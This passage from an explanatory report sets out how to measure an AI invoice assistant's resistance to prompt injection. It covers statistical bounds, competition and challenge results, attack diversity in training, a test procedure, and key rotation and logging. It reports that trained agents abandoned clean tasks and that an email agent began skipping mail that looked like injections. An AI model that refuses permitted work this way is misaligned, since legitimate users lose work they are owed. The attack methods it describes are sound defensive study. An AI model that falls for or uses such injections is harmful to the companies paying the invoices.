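If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

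$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But all ten runs of each scenario used the same injection, and a model that has resisted an injection nine times will probably resist it a tenth. If the runs of a scenario always agreed, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 attempts are worth roughly

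$$\frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth 131, with a bound of 2.3%. The results cannot reveal the correlation, because every run ended the same way.

The difference could decide whether to use a gate. In the earlier example where 1 invoice in 100 is malicious, the assistant should pay $88,000 invoices by itself only if fewer than about 0.47% of forgeries get through. A bound of 0.4% would meet that requirement, but 4% would not. With scenarios as the unit, the company would need about 640 different scenarios without a failure to meet it, and running the same 72 a hundred times each would not help.

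In the same test, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time (about 2 in 2,160 attempts) even with permission checks switched off. Auto mode had almost nothing left to catch, so the test is probably weak evidence of how well it works. The test was more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automated check cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they were a fixed set for the models in the test. Chen and colleagues' results show how much an attacker may gain by tuning again. Neither bound covers a new kind of attack, because both hold only if future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios. Willison asked for more independent confirmation when Anthropic published the result. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack that got past auto mode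 about 80% of the time, according to Willison.

### Inviting the public to attack

A public challenge brings in attackers with ideas the designers would not have had. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address and a file of secrets, and invited people to extract the secrets by email. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that about 6,000 emails failed to extract them.

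Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, an early account of the challenge, that most people made one-off attempts. The agent rarely sent attackers a reply they could learn from, and Irarrázaval thought a patient person exchanging 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one sending 20 variations at once. The agent also recorded in its memory that the volume of mail suggested a security exercise, so it was expecting later attacks. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails that looked like injections. An invoice assistant that did this could also skip real invoices.

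Gray Swan's competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, gave attackers much more information. They could read the conversation before the injection, knew which action to cause, and saw how the agent responded. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes. The email challenge used a newer model and a different task, but the difference in attackers' information may explain much of the gap.

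Successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas. Gray Swan has repeated the event with new scenarios and models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty on both complete agent products and the models inside them. Scores on the older attacks have become less useful. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

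### Many copies of one attack

Developers often train a model on the attacks that worked against it. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where more attacks did not make better training data. Two automated tools attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. One broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while the other broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11.

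The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method. But all three differences were only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first comparison. The results also don't show that training is harmful. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B.

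He and colleagues think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encouraged variety by measuring differences in the text, so one tool could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a similar result from another study, in which adding training attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

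*PIPETTE* addresses this by rewarding the attacking model for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and the system scores from 0 to 1 how fully the strategies already in its collection explain that injection. Only successful attacks earn the extra reward, which is $1 - E$, where $E$ is the score. Agents trained on the resulting attacks fell for at most 10% of adaptive attacks on the 40 tasks.

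Training can also make an agent abandon legitimate work when it sees anything suspicious. With one of the ordinary collections and one training method, the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed 15% of clean tasks, down from 40%.

### A test procedure

For the invoice assistant, a test could go as follows.

1. State what the attacker knows, what they can send, what they see after each attempt and how much they can spend. Assume that they know the design and lack only the secret keys. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers did better when they could read the target's reasoning, so the statement should mention that too.
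2. Check that the attacks work on a version without the gate. An attack that fails everywhere tests nothing. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that never received a reward on most of the models it was supposed to attack, and warns that such a failure is not evidence of robustness.
3. Use several kinds of attack, and list which ones were tried. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. People should attack the gate too, starting with its designers.
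4. Include attacks that try to cause a false alarm, a timeout or a refusal. Mix in honest invoices, especially awkward ones such as a real change of bank, and count how many the gate holds.
5. Let ordinary code decide whether an attack succeeded, by checking where the money would have gone. Nasr and colleagues found that models acting as judges can themselves be fooled.
6. Keep some scenarios hidden from the people who repair the gate, as Apollo Research did with auto mode, and use them for the retest.
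7. Repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the format of their results changes. Repeat it on a schedule as well, because attackers get better models even when the company changes nothing.

The most useful figure to report is the cost per success, which is the testers' total spending, including on failures, divided by the number of successes. In Gray Swan's competition, a success took about 12 attempts on the weakest model and 200 on the strongest. At an assumed 10 cents an attempt, that is $1.20 and $20, far below the value of an invoice. Some studies report the median number of attempts among successful attacks only, which makes a gate look cheaper to beat than it is.

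A test with no successes still gives a rough lower bound on this cost. If successes arrive at a constant rate, a tester who spends $S$ without one can be 95% confident that a success costs at least $S/3$ on average. To show that forging an $88,000 invoice costs more than it brings in, the company would have to spend about $264,000 on failed attacks. If payments were limited to $500, it would have to spend only $1,500. Lowering the limit is much cheaper than proving that the gate is strong. The calculation also assumes that criminals are no better than the testers and cannot reuse one success elsewhere.

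### Replacing a trigger

A company should assume that attackers will eventually learn any trigger they can copy, and plan how to replace it. It can change passwords and keys on a schedule, which is called *rotation*. This limits how long a stolen password or key works, but only if the thief cannot steal the next one the same way. If a supplier emails its new password from a mailbox that a fraudster already reads, the fraudster gets the new password too. A company cannot rotate a writing style, or a weakness in a model it doesn't control.

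How long a developer has to block a forgery depends on how quickly it spreads. The forger in the earlier example needed about 1,700 targets to recover the $50,000 cost of a wording that fooled one model. If they can reach 100 companies an hour, the developer has about 17 hours to block the wording before the forger makes a profit. The first company to notice an attack should therefore report it to the developer at once.

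*Revocation* means withdrawing a credential before it expires. The payment code should be able to revoke one supplier's key without affecting the others, and should hold any unpaid invoices already approved with it. Staff then need another way to reach the supplier, such as the telephone number on file. They should practise this before a real theft to check that they can identify which payments used the key.

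All of this requires good logs. For each decision, the application should record the cues the gate received, their sources, the versions of the model and rules that were running, and the gate's decision. It should store these records where the agent cannot change them. Logs contain text from attackers, so a model that analyses them is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

The company also has to investigate some of the payments that the gate allowed, because a successful forgery looks like an ordinary payment. If 1% of approved payments are forged, checking 300 random ones with the suppliers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery.

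Some patterns in the logs suggest that attackers have learned a trigger or are about to.

| Pattern | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| One sender submits many slightly different versions of a request | Somebody is searching for a version that passes |
| More requests than usual fail exactly one check | Attackers have learned to pass the others |
| Many scores fall just above the cut-off | Attackers can see the score or work it out |
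| A cue becomes common among new senders | The forgery is spreading |
| Approved payments rise without a matching rise in orders | Forged invoices are getting through |

Each pattern can also have an innocent cause. For instance, an update to popular accounting software could change hundreds of suppliers' invoices overnight. Before replacing anything, the company should compare the suspicious requests with ones it has confirmed by telephone.

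Reacting to every sign of danger would give attackers another way to cause trouble. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* describes an experiment with only 16 to 18 pairs of prinias in each group. After seeing a dummy cuckoo finch near the nest, 58% of pairs rejected a foreign egg. About as many (63%) did so after seeing a dummy of a similar-looking harmless bird, compared with 39% after seeing a dummy that looked different. A fraudster could send many crude forgeries to make a company hold its honest suppliers' invoices. The gate should therefore become stricter only when forgeries pass a check or come close to passing it, and the stricter rule should have an expiry date.
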